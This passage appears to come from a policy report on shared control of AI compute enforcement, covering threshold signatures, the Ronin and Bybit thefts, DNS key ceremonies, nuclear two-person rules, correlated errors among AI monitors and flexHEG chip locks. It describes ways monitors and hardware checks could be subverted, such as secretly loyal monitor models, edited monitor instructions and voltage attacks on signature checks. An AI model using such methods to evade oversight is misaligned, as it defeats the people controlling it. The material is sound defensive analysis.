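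A similar procedure lets the current holders issue shares to a new group without changing the public key. If one approver leaves, their old share is useless on its own. But k former approvers who kept their old shares could go on signing indefinitely, and only a new key pair would stop them. Replacing a holder is simpler where the machine counts separate signatures, because the administrator only has to remember to delete one public key from the list.

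### Whether an observer can tell who signed

Separate signatures show which keys approved an order. An ordinary threshold signature looks the same whichever holders took part, so an outsider learns only that enough of them did. Cryptographers have also designed intermediate schemes that let a designated party identify the signers later.

Whether signers can be identified affects the risk of both missed and wrongful actions. Suppose five states vote on disabling chips in a powerful neighbour's data centre. If the neighbour can see who signed, it can punish them, and fear of this may deter states from approving a justified action. But a state whose signature is hidden can help authorise a wrongful action and deny it afterwards. Identifiable signers seem safer for the harshest responses, because approvers who abuse the system should have to answer for it, but small states might refuse to join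 on those terms.

Neither kind of signature records a refusal, so the signatures don't distinguish a holder who rejected the order from one who never saw it. Identifying who blocked an action requires approvers to sign their refusals too.

### A test with halted AI agents

Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, tested k-of-n approval in a system for controlling AI agents. Monitoring software halts an agent, without involving the signers, when its behaviour drifts too far from a baseline. If the problem persists, the signers decide whether to let the agent resume, refuse permanently or reset the baseline. If they do nothing, the agent stays halted.

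For the threshold test, Fernandez registered three signers and ran seven scenarios 1,000 times each. The software accepted every record that had enough genuine signatures. It rejected records with one signature when the threshold was two, and records with two signatures when the threshold was three. It also rejected a genuine signature paired with a forged one, and a record that counted the same signer twice. All 7,000 runs gave the expected result, but the software applies the same fixed checks every time, so the repetitions add little to the evidence from the seven scenarios.

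In a further experiment, Fernandez submitted one validly signed record 1,000 times. The software accepted all 1,000 copies when it checked only that the record was less than 300 seconds old, but accepted only the first when it also kept a list of the record numbers it had already used. Without such a list, someone who intercepted a genuine order to disable chips could send it again after the operator had switched them back on.

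Fernandez also entered a wrong public key for one signer, and the software rejected all 1,000 of that signer's genuine signatures. Fernandez counts this as a success because no false signature was accepted, but an enforcement system would have lost one of its approvers. Fernandez did not test an attack in which an intruder puts their own key on the list and signs with it. The signature check would accept that signature, so the design relies instead on a rule that any change to the list needs its own signed approval.

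None of these tests measures whether signers judge well. In a separate simulation with one registered signer, a software rule decided in place of a person. With the default settings, the rule let the agent resume in all 1,800 cases that reached it. With stricter settings and equally valid signatures, it let the agent resume in 1,037 cases, refused in 727 and reset the baseline in 36.

### A lost key at the cryptographers' association

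In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the leading scholarly society for cryptography, had to throw out an election for three directors and four officers. *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* (Turner, 2025) reports that members voted from 17 October to 16 November using an online system called Helios. Three trustees each held part of the key material for decrypting the result, and the system needed all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to read individual votes. Two trustees delivered their parts, but the third had irretrievably lost his private key, so nobody could recover the tally.

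The IACR scheduled a new election for 21 November to 20 December, with the same candidates and a 2-of-3 threshold. The trustee, Moti Yung, resigned, and Michel Abdalla replaced him. A reader's comment on *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (Schneier, 2025) points out that any two trustees can now decrypt the votes without the third, which the old rule prevented.

The 2-of-3 rule was probably worth the tradeoff. If each trustee independently has a 5% chance of losing a key, the 3-of-3 rule fails 14.3% of the time and the 2-of-3 rule 0.7%. These figures cover only accidental loss, but that is the risk the association had failed to plan for.

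A lost key has the same effect as a veto but is harder to deal with. The other approvers can bargain with a state that refuses to sign, but they can't recover a deleted key. A state that wants to block an action could also claim to have lost its key, and the others would struggle to prove otherwise. The IACR could ask its members to vote again, but if an enforcement system needed every holder's share to sign an order, losing one would block the response until somebody installed a new public key on every machine.

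### Nine keys, one attacker

The theft from Ronin in 2022 was the opposite failure. Ronin is a blockchain network that Sky Mavis built for its game Axie Infinity. A "bridge" held users' money and released it when five of nine validators, the computers that confirm transactions, signed a withdrawal. On 23 March an attacker withdrew 173,600 ether and 25.5 million units of the dollar-linked token USDC, together worth $625 million according to Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach*.

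Sky Mavis ran four of the nine validators, one short of the five needed to approve a transaction. Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022) explains how the attacker got the fifth signature. In November 2021, Sky Mavis asked the Axie DAO, a separate organisation that ran another validator, for help with an overloaded network. The DAO let Sky Mavis sign certain transactions on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission. The attacker compromised one Sky Mavis employee, got into the company's systems, and could then obtain all five signatures without breaking the cryptography.

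The theft went unnoticed for six days, until a user tried to withdraw 5,000 ether and could not. Sky Mavis had no proper system for spotting large withdrawals. Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) confirms that the signatures showed which five validators had approved the theft, but not who had used their keys. The FBI later attributed the attack to Lazarus Group, hackers based in North Korea.

Sky Mavis had originally required five of nine validators to approve a withdrawal, because some validators lagged behind or got stuck and a higher threshold would have delayed honest withdrawals. After the theft it raised the threshold to eight. That would have stopped an attacker with five keys, but it also meant that any two validators could block withdrawals. A company running four validators could freeze everyone's money, either deliberately or through an ordinary outage.

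Ronin blamed the small number of validators and planned to have 21 within months and eventually more than 100. More validators help only if different people control them. Under a majority rule, a company that ran 60 of 100 validators would be as dangerous as one that could sign for five of nine. Five states with one key each could recreate the problem by storing their keys with the same cloud company, or by letting one member sign for the others during a busy month. Any such delegation should expire automatically, since the DAO's delegation outlasted its purpose by three months and nobody noticed.

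### The internet's root-zone ceremonies

The domain name system, which translates names such as example.org into network addresses, has optional signatures that let computers check whether an answer is genuine. The chain of signatures starts from one key at the root of the system. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) manages this key through its IANA unit and has let outsiders share control of it since 2010.

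IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires the key to stay in tamper-resistant hardware at two secure sites, one in California and one in Virginia, and to leave it only as an encrypted backup. Three of seven "crypto officers" have to activate the hardware with smart cards. The cards are kept in deposit boxes at the sites, and the officers hold the keys to the boxes. All the cards have the same published PIN, 11223344, so security depends on physical possession of the cards. Another key protects the backups, and IANA has split it into seven shares, any five of which can recover it.

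The policy guards against both failures described above. The holders come from separate organisations with no affiliation to ICANN or to Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. This makes it harder for one intruder to reach several of them, as happened at Ronin. Those who hold recovery shares must prove once a year that they still have them, so a loss like the IACR's should be noticed before anyone needs the share. IANA must also keep written plans for losing several shares at once.

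About four times a year, some of the officers meet for a *key ceremony*, where they follow a detailed script while cameras stream every step. The latest took place in Virginia on 12 November 2026 and produced signatures for the first quarter of 2027. IANA posted the annotated script, footage from three cameras and the computer logs on its page for *Root KSK Ceremony 63* (2026), where anyone can check them.

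Two incidents in 2020 tested the arrangement. In February, the lock on a safe at the California site failed, and the safe would not open. *Root KSK Management in 2020* (Davies, 2020) describes about 20 hours of drilling over two days. As the drilling went on, Davies, who ran the IANA services, worried that the officers would have to fly home before the safe was open. The ceremony took place four days late.

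The pandemic then made it almost impossible for the officers to travel to the April ceremony. Four of the seven sent their credentials to ICANN staff in Los Angeles, who stood in for them. The Register (2020) reports that the officers wrapped their deposit-box keys in opaque material and sealed them in tamper-evident bags, which stayed shut until the ceremony so that each owner could inspect the key by video. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the staff also produced nine months of signatures instead of three to avoid another meeting that year. Davies said that spreading holders around the world to prevent collusion is "your worst enemy" in this kind of emergency.

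Myasoedov (2020) had objected beforehand that using the officers' credentials in their absence would "shatter confidence" in the whole model. Davies (2020), in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony*, replied that confidence also came from letting anyone watch and having an outside firm audit the process. That answer is reasonable for the root zone, where the ceremony signs routine data and the operator can replace the key if it detects misuse. It would be weaker for an order to disable a rival's chips, because the order would take effect immediately, before the audit.

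The officers don't have a veto. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) allows staff to drill open the deposit boxes on camera if the officers cannot attend and the current signatures are about to expire. If neither site is accessible, staff may create a temporary key elsewhere and publish it. These powers prevent a missed signature, but they also let the operator act without the officers. The officers' control therefore depends on who may declare an emergency, and Davies acknowledged that in early 2020 the exact conditions "had not been well defined". A government that hosted an AI enforcement system and had similar emergency powers could use them to bypass the other approvers.

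The ceremonies are also slow to arrange. The policy requires IANA to be able to hold one with at least 30 days' notice, which is too long if a forbidden training run will finish next week. The ceremonies are a better model for scheduled approvals, such as renewing operating licences, than for an emergency shutdown.

### What a valid signature proves

If the cryptography is secure and the machine's list of keys is correct, a valid k-of-n approval proves that at least k of the registered keys, or k shares of a common key, were used to approve one exact message. This prevents abuses such as a lone official faking colleagues' consent or an intruder using approval for an inspection to order a shutdown.

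The cryptography that protects a split key may eventually be broken. On 2 December 2026, US agencies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting some current cryptography. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, notes that the agencies saw no immediate, widespread threat and that officials have not named the algorithms. If someone could forge signatures from a public key alone, splitting the private key would not stop them, because they would not need any of the shares. An enforcement system therefore needs a way to change algorithms. The approvers would have to authorise the change while their old signatures were still trustworthy, and if that required unanimous consent, any one of them could delay it.

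Treating a key's signature as its owner's consent assumes that the owner kept control of the key, which was false at Ronin. Even when the owner does control the key, a signature is little evidence of why they signed. A minister who signs under threat of sanctions from another government produces the same valid signature as one who signs from conviction. An approver may also sign in good faith based on false evidence. In Fernandez's design, the signed record includes a fingerprint of the agent's activity log, so nobody can later swap in a different log. But the halted system compiles that evidence itself, and the signature cannot show that the evidence was true or that the signer read it.

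Fernandez states that a holder with a valid key can sign a malicious decision and that the software will accept it. The record then makes it very hard for the signer to deny responsibility. This deters a signer who expects to face a court, a parliament or an angry ally afterwards. It would do little to deter the leaders of a successful coup, who would control the courts.

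## Two-person rules and separate AI monitors

A valid signature does not show that the signer understood the order. Nuclear forces address a similar problem by never leaving one person alone with a weapon and by choosing a second person who would notice a wrong act. An enforcement system could apply this rule to the staff who run its AI monitor. It could also have rival parties each run their own monitor on the same data centres.

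### The nuclear two-person rule

*Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the US Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, describes the *two-person rule* as the most important part of procedural security. The rule requires at least two people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon. Both must know the task and be able to detect incorrect or unauthorised actions. Both must also have passed a screening of their security clearance, health, personnel file and qualifications, and their superiors re-examine them periodically.

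The two-person rule is meant to prevent anyone acting alone from carrying out a wrong or unauthorised procedure, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force Instruction 91-104 (Two-Person Concept)* (2013). Staff may break the rule in an emergency that immediately threatens people's safety or a weapon's security. War-plan exercises do not count as emergencies, so a commander can't suspend the rule by announcing a drill.

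The details differ between countries. *Pressing the Button* (Lewis and Tertrais, 2019) describes systems in which two people make a movement at the same time or enter separate parts of one code. Elsewhere, a second official verifies each step and reports to different superiors, or separate chains of command control the launchers and the warheads.

The *permissive action link*, the weapon lock that Sastry and colleagues cited as a precedent, supports these procedures by preventing anyone from arming or launching a weapon without the right code. The lock checks the code, not the number of people present, so it enforces a two-person rule only if each person knows just part of the code. Some early four-digit locks worked this way. Later models accept six or twelve digits and disable the weapon after too many wrong attempts. Codes also help against collusion, which the two-person rule does not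 prevent. US missile crews need a launch code from outside, so two crew members who conspired would still lack that code.

Lewis and Tertrais distinguish the authority to order a nuclear launch from the ability to carry it out. The two-person rule divides only the ability. In the United States the president alone has the authority, and the rule makes it more likely that the weapons respond to the president and nobody else, but it offers little protection against a reckless president. In an enforcement system, a two-person rule could stop a technician from disabling a company's chips over a grudge. If the law let one minister order shutdowns, the rule would leave that power intact. Dividing it would require a k-of-n vote or something similar.

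### Always and never

A nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and never detonate otherwise. Lewis and Tertrais credit Peter Feaver with naming this the *always/never dilemma*. Precautions against unauthorised use can also obstruct authorised use, so a state that fears a surprise attack may prefer fewer locks, or let commanders in the field launch without further orders. The unlock code for US land-based missiles was reportedly eight zeros for years, although the Air Force has denied this. Such a code would have made the lock quick to open but almost useless.

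An enforcement system fails at "always" when it misses an action it should have taken, and at "never" when it acts wrongfully. For "never", nuclear weapon designers require that the probability of a premature detonation not exceed one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, or one in a million in an accident. A switch called a stronglink blocks electrical power until it receives a distinctive signal. A weaklink breaks under relatively mild stress, so that a crash or fire disables the weapon before the stronglink fails.

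A damaged nuclear weapon does nothing, which is the safe outcome. An order to disable chips also has no effect if the monitor breaks or the network link goes down, but then the chips keep running, which is dangerous if they are being used for a forbidden training run. Engineers who copied nuclear practice without noticing this difference would build a system that lets the forbidden run continue when the system fails.

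The accident standard also depends on independence. Designers estimate that one stronglink fails less than once in a thousand accidents, and they reach one in a million by fitting two that respond to different signals. Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if no single flaw or fire would defeat both. Two human approvers or two AI monitors need the same independence, which is harder to establish for them.

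A rule can require a decision-maker to consult others without giving them a veto. Lewis and Tertrais suggest, for example, that Congress could require the president, if time allows, to consult the vice president, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff before using nuclear weapons. They found no evidence that adversaries regard states that decide collectively as less credible. A similar duty to consult would be a modest check on an official who can order enforcement alone. It would take little time, but a determined official could ignore the advice.

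### Applying the rule to the staff of an AI monitor

One employee with the right access could make an AI monitor useless without touching a cryptographic key. At least four actions should therefore require a second person's approval.

| Act | What one person could do alone | What the second person should examine |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the monitor's model or instructions | Tell it to treat one company's traffic as routine | How the old and new versions report the same test cases |
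| Altering an alarm threshold | Set it just above the traffic of a favoured developer | Which past alerts would disappear |
| Suppressing an alert | Close a genuine case as a sensor fault | The raw records behind the alert |
| Issuing an enforcement order | Disable a rival's chips | The exact order and the finding behind it |

Raising an alert should not require a second person's approval, because that person could block the alert by refusing. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends that government systems automatically report suspicious AI behaviour to oversight bodies, such as courts or legislative committees. An AI monitor could likewise send every alert to several parties at once, so that if an employee at one of them closed the case, the others would still have copies.

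Changing the model is the hardest action to check, because a trained model consists of billions of numbers, called weights, and a reviewer learns very little by reading them. Forethought's coup report recommends taking a digital fingerprint of a model straight after training, storing it in several safe places and comparing it regularly with the model in use. The second approver could then confirm that the current monitor is the one the approvers tested. The fingerprint would not reveal a secret loyalty that the model already had when it was tested.

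To check whether an updated monitor overlooks violations, the second approver could keep a private collection of staged violations and run the old and new versions on it. If the old version reports 48 of 50 and the new one reports 31, the approver has a good reason to refuse the update. But a monitor that overlooks only one company's training runs would pass unless some of the staged cases imitated that company's runs.

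Forethought also suggests having different teams specify a model's behaviour and train the model, and having several people review all the code, though it notes that two people could still conspire to write and approve harmful code. It expects the greatest insider threat to come from senior executives, who may already have broad access or demand it. A two-person rule therefore has to bind the head of the organisation, who should not be able to suspend it alone.

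Developers already use the two-person rule to protect model weights from theft. When Anthropic introduced stricter security for its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025, it included two-party authorisation for access to the weights, which makes it harder for one employee to copy the model. This would not by itself protect an AI monitor, because an employee can redirect a monitor by editing a few lines of its instructions without touching the weights. An enforcement system would need two-party authorisation for changes to those instructions, the alarm thresholds and the list of sites that the monitor watches.

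### How a second approval becomes empty

Suppose two people would each wrongly approve 10% of the bad requests they read. If both read every request and judge independently, 1% of bad requests pass. If the second person follows the first in 80% of cases and judges independently in the rest, 8.2% pass, which is little better than the 10% with one approver, though the log would still show two approvals for each.

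Deference is one reason a two-person rule can fail. Lewis and Tertrais expect military discipline to lead troops to obey a launch order in the vast majority of cases, and think troops might carry out even an irrational order during a crisis. At least one US submarine captain has said he would insist on confirmation and a justification for a launch order in peacetime. A junior analyst whose director wants to close an alert may find it harder to insist on a justification. It would help if the analyst recorded a judgement before seeing the director's.

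Haste can also weaken a two-person rule. If a monitor produces 400 alerts a day and a proper second reading takes two minutes, reading them all takes more than 13 hours, so a single reviewer would have to skip some or approve them unread. The operator could hire more reviewers, or reserve second readings for alerts about large clusters and a random sample of the rest. Without the sample, a dishonest employee could avoid a second reading by relabeling a large case as a small one.

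A two-person rule is weaker when both approvers have the same employer, even if both read carefully, because the same manager can threaten to dismiss them. A second approver from another state or organisation would be freer to refuse but might know less about the system, and an official who cannot interpret the logs does not meet the nuclear requirement of being able to detect a wrong act. Outside approvers therefore need training, regular access, and enough time on site to learn what normal traffic looks like.

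Operators can check whether second approvers actually review requests by occasionally inserting some that any attentive person should refuse, then counting how many are refused. Somebody other than the approvers' manager should choose these test requests, because the manager could warn the approvers.

### The false display at Bybit

In February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion worth of ether from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit. Several authorised people had to sign any transfer from the wallet, but the attackers had tampered with the software the signers used to review transactions. It displayed a routine transfer, while the transaction they signed gave the attackers control of the wallet. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea.

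The Ronin attacker had obtained enough keys to sign transactions alone. At Bybit, the signers kept their keys and used them as intended, but their display showed false transaction details. More signers would have helped only if some of them had checked the transaction without relying on that display.

Approvers in an enforcement system could sign a message that differs from what their screens show. The screens might show the data hall where the monitor found a forbidden training run, while the message they are about to sign targets a rival's hall. To guard against this, each approver could use a separate device, from a different supplier, that decodes the message and displays the target and action before they sign. The device should be simple enough for each party to inspect.

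If all the approvers read the same AI monitor's summary of an order, they would learn only what the order does. They would need another source to check whether it is justified.

### Acting on either report or on both

Rival parties could each run their own AI monitor. They would also need separate sensors to guard against fabricated logs. The parties must then decide what to do when only one monitor reports a violation.

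Suppose each of two monitors detects 90% of violations and wrongly reports 5% of innocent sites. If their errors are independent, both miss 1% of violations. If the errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both miss is m² + ρm(1−m), where m is the miss rate of one monitor. Replacing m with the false alarm rate gives the probability that both wrongly report an innocent site. The last two rows below use a correlation of 0.46, roughly what one study of language models from different companies measured on a mixture of tests.

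| | One monitor | Act if either reports | Act only if both report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations detected, independent errors | 90% | 99% | 81% |
| Innocent sites reported, independent errors | 5% | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Violations detected, correlated errors | 90% | 94.9% | 85.1% |
| Innocent sites reported, correlated errors | 5% | 7.6% | 2.4% |

Acting when either report flags a violation reduces missed violations, while acting only when both do reduces wrongful actions. If the reports' errors are correlated, the "either" rule misses about 5% of violations instead of 1%, and false alarms under the "both" rule become almost ten times as common.

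These figures assume that both parties run their monitors honestly. Under a "both" rule, a state can protect its own companies by muting its monitor, so each party has a veto over findings. Under an "either" rule, a state can trigger action against a rival by fabricating a report. As with approval thresholds, the milder response can have the looser rule, so that either report triggers an inspection but disabling chips requires both. If only one monitor reports, the inspectors' finding could replace the missing report, so that a state couldn't block the harsher response just by muting its monitor.

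### Paired processors from rival blocs

In flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs), a security processor attached to each AI chip applies the ruleset. States may fear that whoever designed this processor left a backdoor in it. For mutually suspicious blocs, Aarne and Petrie propose passing everything through two processors built to the same specification, one designed and manufactured by each bloc. If their outputs differ, the device can lock.

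To run a forbidden computation unnoticed, a bloc would then have to compromise its rival's processor as well as its own. Countries outside both blocs could also trust the device, as long as they believed the blocs would not collude. Aarne and Petrie expect duplication to raise costs somewhat and suggest that an increase in security overhead from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost would be tolerable.

The blocs still share one component, the mechanism that compares the outputs. Anyone who could alter it could make a mismatch look like a match, so both blocs must trust the tamper-resistant enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest nesting several enclosures, each from a different bloc. They leave the technical details of the pairing for later work.

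Locking on a mismatch also lets either bloc stop the device, since a processor with a hidden flaw could produce a wrong output on command. The design therefore protects better against secretly granted permission than against sabotage. Aarne and Petrie see a similar danger in having each bloc build the security hardware for the other's chips. They think this could work for the enclosure but probably not for the processor, because the bloc that designed it might exploit flaws in the operating-licence mechanism to restrict its rival.

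The lock would not suit AI monitors, because two honest monitors will often disagree. Two processors that follow the same exact specification should give identical outputs, so any difference indicates a fault or tampering. With the independent error rates above, two AI monitors would disagree on 18% of violations and 9.5% of innocent sites. Shutting down a data centre at every disagreement would cause more wrongful shutdowns than relying on either monitor alone, so a disagreement is better treated as a reason to send people to investigate.

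### How often different models make the same mistakes

Shared errors limit how much a monitor from another company can add, and Li and Hai found them even between model families. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured them in more than 350 models. In a set of 71 models answering multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with one third if they had chosen randomly among the wrong answers.

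Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, but the difference was only about two percentage points in that set and seven in a larger one. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. An enforcement system that used the two best models available might therefore have less independent monitors than one that used mediocre models, but it would still need accurate monitors.

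Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, reached a similar result with newer models. Among 15 models from nine companies, the average error correlation on a mixture of tests was 0.528 within a company and 0.459 between companies. On a harder test, the figures were 0.402 and 0.380. Using models from different companies reduced the correlation only slightly in both cases.

Some enforcement findings would require judgement under uncertainty, as forecasting does. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. Human forecasters' errors typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research that used different questions. The models are now old, so the exact figure may differ for current ones.

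Some of the measured overlap may be harmless. If a test's answer key is wrong, good models will all appear to make the same mistake. When a question has no correct answer, agreement may only mean that one view is more sensible. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026), sixteen models judged fifteen cases without a correct answer and together contributed the equivalent of 1.69 independent voices. One model, run repeatedly on the same case, contributed 1.43. These figures measure how varied the opinions were, not whether any were wrong. Still, sixteen approvals from such a panel would add very little to a single approval.

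Medical tests offer clearer examples of shared error, because experts can identify what the models missed. *ClinEdge* (2026) tested seven systems on difficult patient cases. Pairs of systems agreed on 74.4% of verdicts, against the 66.8% expected if their failures had been independent. On one hip X-ray, all seven missed the same second fracture. No system expressed doubt or declined to answer on the cases it failed, so a human supervisor would have had no warning.

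A majority vote among models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model scored 90.5%. When models got a question wrong, 87% of them on average chose the same wrong answer. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a vote can't identify which one. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) found the same pattern with seven models. The best scored 95.3%, while the group's most common answer scored 88.6%. Their errors were so correlated that the seven were worth about 2.6 independent models.

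AI monitors have an advantage here because inspectors can visit any site that one of them reports, without knowing in advance which monitor is right. An "either" rule could therefore act on correct reports that a majority vote would reject. Each extra monitor would also add false alarms, so the rule works only while inspectors can keep up with the reports.

Even an "either" rule misses a violation that every monitor overlooks. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 companies, and all 67 models failed the same 17 problems (5.2%). If the models' errors had been independent, all 67 would almost never have failed a problem that each had an even chance of solving. Chen also proves that correlations between pairs cannot determine how often a whole group fails, so three monitors could look reasonably independent when compared two at a time and still all miss the same violations.

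The format of the task also matters. Chen asked models the same 79 science questions with and without a list of possible answers. Every model got ten of the questions wrong when they had to write their own answers, but there was no question that they all got wrong when they could choose from the list. An AI monitor's work resembles the harder version, because nobody gives it a short list of ways a company might be hiding a training run.

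### Choosing monitors that fail differently

A second model can still prevent a mistake by disagreeing with the first. In *Viva La Vida* (2026), several AI verifiers checked attempts to solve an open mathematical problem. In three of twelve rounds, a Gemini model approved an attempt that a GPT model rejected, so a system that relied on the Gemini model alone would have announced a solution three times. Twelve rounds is a small sample.

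Chen also found that mixing models of similar accuracy helps. In one test, groups of three different models beat three answers from the best single model by an average of 2.7 percentage points. When the members differed in accuracy, a majority vote usually did worse than the best member. A weak monitor from a friendly supplier can therefore make a joint finding worse, especially if the rule gives it an equal vote.

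The supplier is a poor guide to which models will complement each other. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) tested a Gemma auditor alongside Qwen models. The Gemma model and the larger Qwen model made more similar errors than the larger and smaller Qwen models did. The greatest improvement came from pairing a model that was reluctant to reach a verdict with a decisive one. Six combinations are only weak evidence for a general rule, but pairing a monitor that reports too readily with one that reports too rarely might help.

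In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) offer a way to estimate independence without access to a model's internals. They collected answers to 100 open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how well a compression program could shorten two models' answers together, since texts that share patterns compress well as a pair. After removing the effect of how often each character appeared, they compared these measurements with the models' errors on ten unrelated sets of tests.

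The most different pairs still had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. Differences in the meaning of the answers predicted almost nothing. A buyer could use this method to shorten a list of candidate monitors, but Tieman and Markou did not test whether groups chosen this way perform better.

### Buying from several providers

Forethought advises governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Under the military version, which it calls "balance of production", no single provider should supply enough autonomous systems to make a coup possible by subverting them. It adds that having several manufacturers is not enough if they all use AI from one developer, because that developer could subvert every product. Different AI projects should therefore supply the systems that design and pilot the weapons.

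The measurements of shared error do not refute this advice, because they concern honest mistakes and Forethought is worried about sabotage. If a company trains its monitor to ignore its own data centres, there is no reason to expect a rival's monitor to contain the same instruction, however similar the two models are on mathematics tests. Buying from several providers is a reasonable defence against a secret loyalty, but a much weaker one against a new way of disguising a training run that all the models overlook.

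Even the defence against sabotage depends on the monitors being truly separate. Kim and colleagues found two models, one sold by Google and the other by Writer, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the models, but a common origin is one possible explanation, and it would matter to a government that had bought both as independent monitors. Contracts could require suppliers to disclose which other models they used in development, and buyers could test for suspicious similarity themselves.

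The leading suppliers of AI models are also the companies whose training runs an enforcement system would monitor, so no company's model should be the only monitor of its own data centres. Rivals' models could monitor them, but rivals gain if a competitor loses its chips, so a rival's report should lead to an inspection before anything harsher. Forethought notes that mutual monitoring needs projects of similar capability. If one developer were far ahead, its systems might deceive everyone else's monitors.

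One company's model can also overrate another's monitor when auditing it. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrates models less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. Auditors therefore need to test monitors on known violations, such as training runs that inspectors have staged. They should record each monitor's score and the number of violations that every monitor misses.

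Such tests need many trials. Chen calculates that a group of models that never fails together in 130 trials could still have a true joint failure rate as high as 3%. Staged violations also cover only the methods the inspectors thought of. Human inspectors and electricity meters are useful additions because they can fail for different reasons than a language model does. A company might disguise its network traffic well enough to fool every AI monitor and still have to explain its power consumption.

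## AI chips that obey only jointly signed instructions

After the approvers agree on a response, somebody still has to carry it out. The company that owns the chips may not cooperate, and the state that hosts them may side with the company. Some engineers therefore want the chips themselves to check for the approvers' signatures, so that a chip without valid signed instructions stops or slows down wherever it is.

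The most detailed proposal of this kind is *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* (flexHEG). An early memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), argued that governments can impose safety rules on AI only if they can be sure that no serious attempt to break them would succeed. The British research agency ARIA then commissioned a three-part study, published in 2025. Its parts are an overview, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a technical volume, and the volume on international security by Aarne and Petrie.

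### The guarantee processor and its enclosure

A flexHEG device adds a *guarantee processor* and a sealed enclosure to an AI chip. The guarantee processor sits between the chip and everything else, reads the data and instructions that pass in and out, and can block the chip from operating. The enclosure surrounds both the chip and the processor. If sensors in the enclosure detect tampering, they wipe the device's secret keys and can blow microscopic fuses that destroy the chip. The sensors work separately from the guarantee processor, so nobody can trigger them remotely.

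Software alone would be cheaper to deploy, but it offers less protection. According to IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a claim about a computation without revealing its contents, still require far too much computation to be used for AI.

The approvers' public keys go into the guarantee processor during assembly. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) gives pseudocode in which the processor accepts a firmware update once k of the listed signers have signed it. This count is easy to program, and Fernandez's software for halted AI agents has already passed similar tests. The greater danger is that Petrie and Aarne allow an approved update to change the list of signers and the number of signatures that later updates need. Under a 4-of-5 rule, four approvers could sign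 an update that removes the fifth, who would then have no vote on any later rule. A state that joins in return for a lasting say should insist that changes to the list need unanimous consent, even if ordinary updates do not.

The check also runs on hardware in the suspect's own building. An attacker who disturbs the voltage just as a device checks a signature can sometimes make it accept firmware that nobody approved. Engineers can defend against this by repeating the check, but the enclosure should keep the attacker's tools from reaching the chip at all. In early 2025, Petrie and Aarne knew of only four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, a certification scheme for secure hardware, and thought that states could probably break the best current enclosures. An enclosure for AI chips must also let out up to 1,200 watts of heat per chip. Early flexHEG devices would therefore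 still need occasional inspections.

### Licences for particular devices and rules for all of them

Approvers could control these devices through operating licences or the ruleset. A licence can apply to a single device, so approvers can withhold licences from a company that has broken the limits and keep renewing everyone else's. A ruleset normally binds every device equally. It might block training runs above a set amount of computation unless the model passes certain safety tests.

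Licences work well for punishment because the decision to punish may depend on facts that a chip cannot detect, such as whether its owner turned away inspectors. They also make discrimination easy, because the approvers can withhold a licence for any reason. A ruleset is harder to use against a rival, though Aarne and Petrie mention that a controlling group could slow down a type of chip or model that mainly one state uses.

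Withholding a licence stops chips more slowly than ordering them to stop, but it is the only reliable way to disable them remotely. The owner controls what information reaches the chips and can block a stop order, but cannot forge the licence they need to keep running. In the case of the 20,000 chips, the harshest response is an order that disables them at once, which would fail if the owner cut the connection. If licences last three months, a company caught at a random moment has an average of six weeks left on its licence, which may be enough to finish a training run.

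Shorter licences would speed up enforcement, but an outage among the approvers could then halt lawful work within days. For isolated data centres, Petrie and Aarne suggest delivering frequent licences through data diodes, which carry data in only one direction. They also see a risk in measuring a licence by the chip's work cycles instead of clock time, because an owner could leave chips idle and save up the allowance.

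Licences can also support other parts of the system. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes chips that regularly send certificates of their work and lose functions if no confirmation comes back. A licence can also specify the oldest firmware version a device may run. Whoever issues licences can then make owners install a ruleset the approvers have signed, but cannot write a new one.

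If any one of five major states can sign a licence, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, a chip stops only when all five refuse. This protects a small country's data centres from one hostile state as long as another of the five is willing to sign. But each of the five can license its own companies, whatever the other four decide, so the rule cannot restrain any of them.

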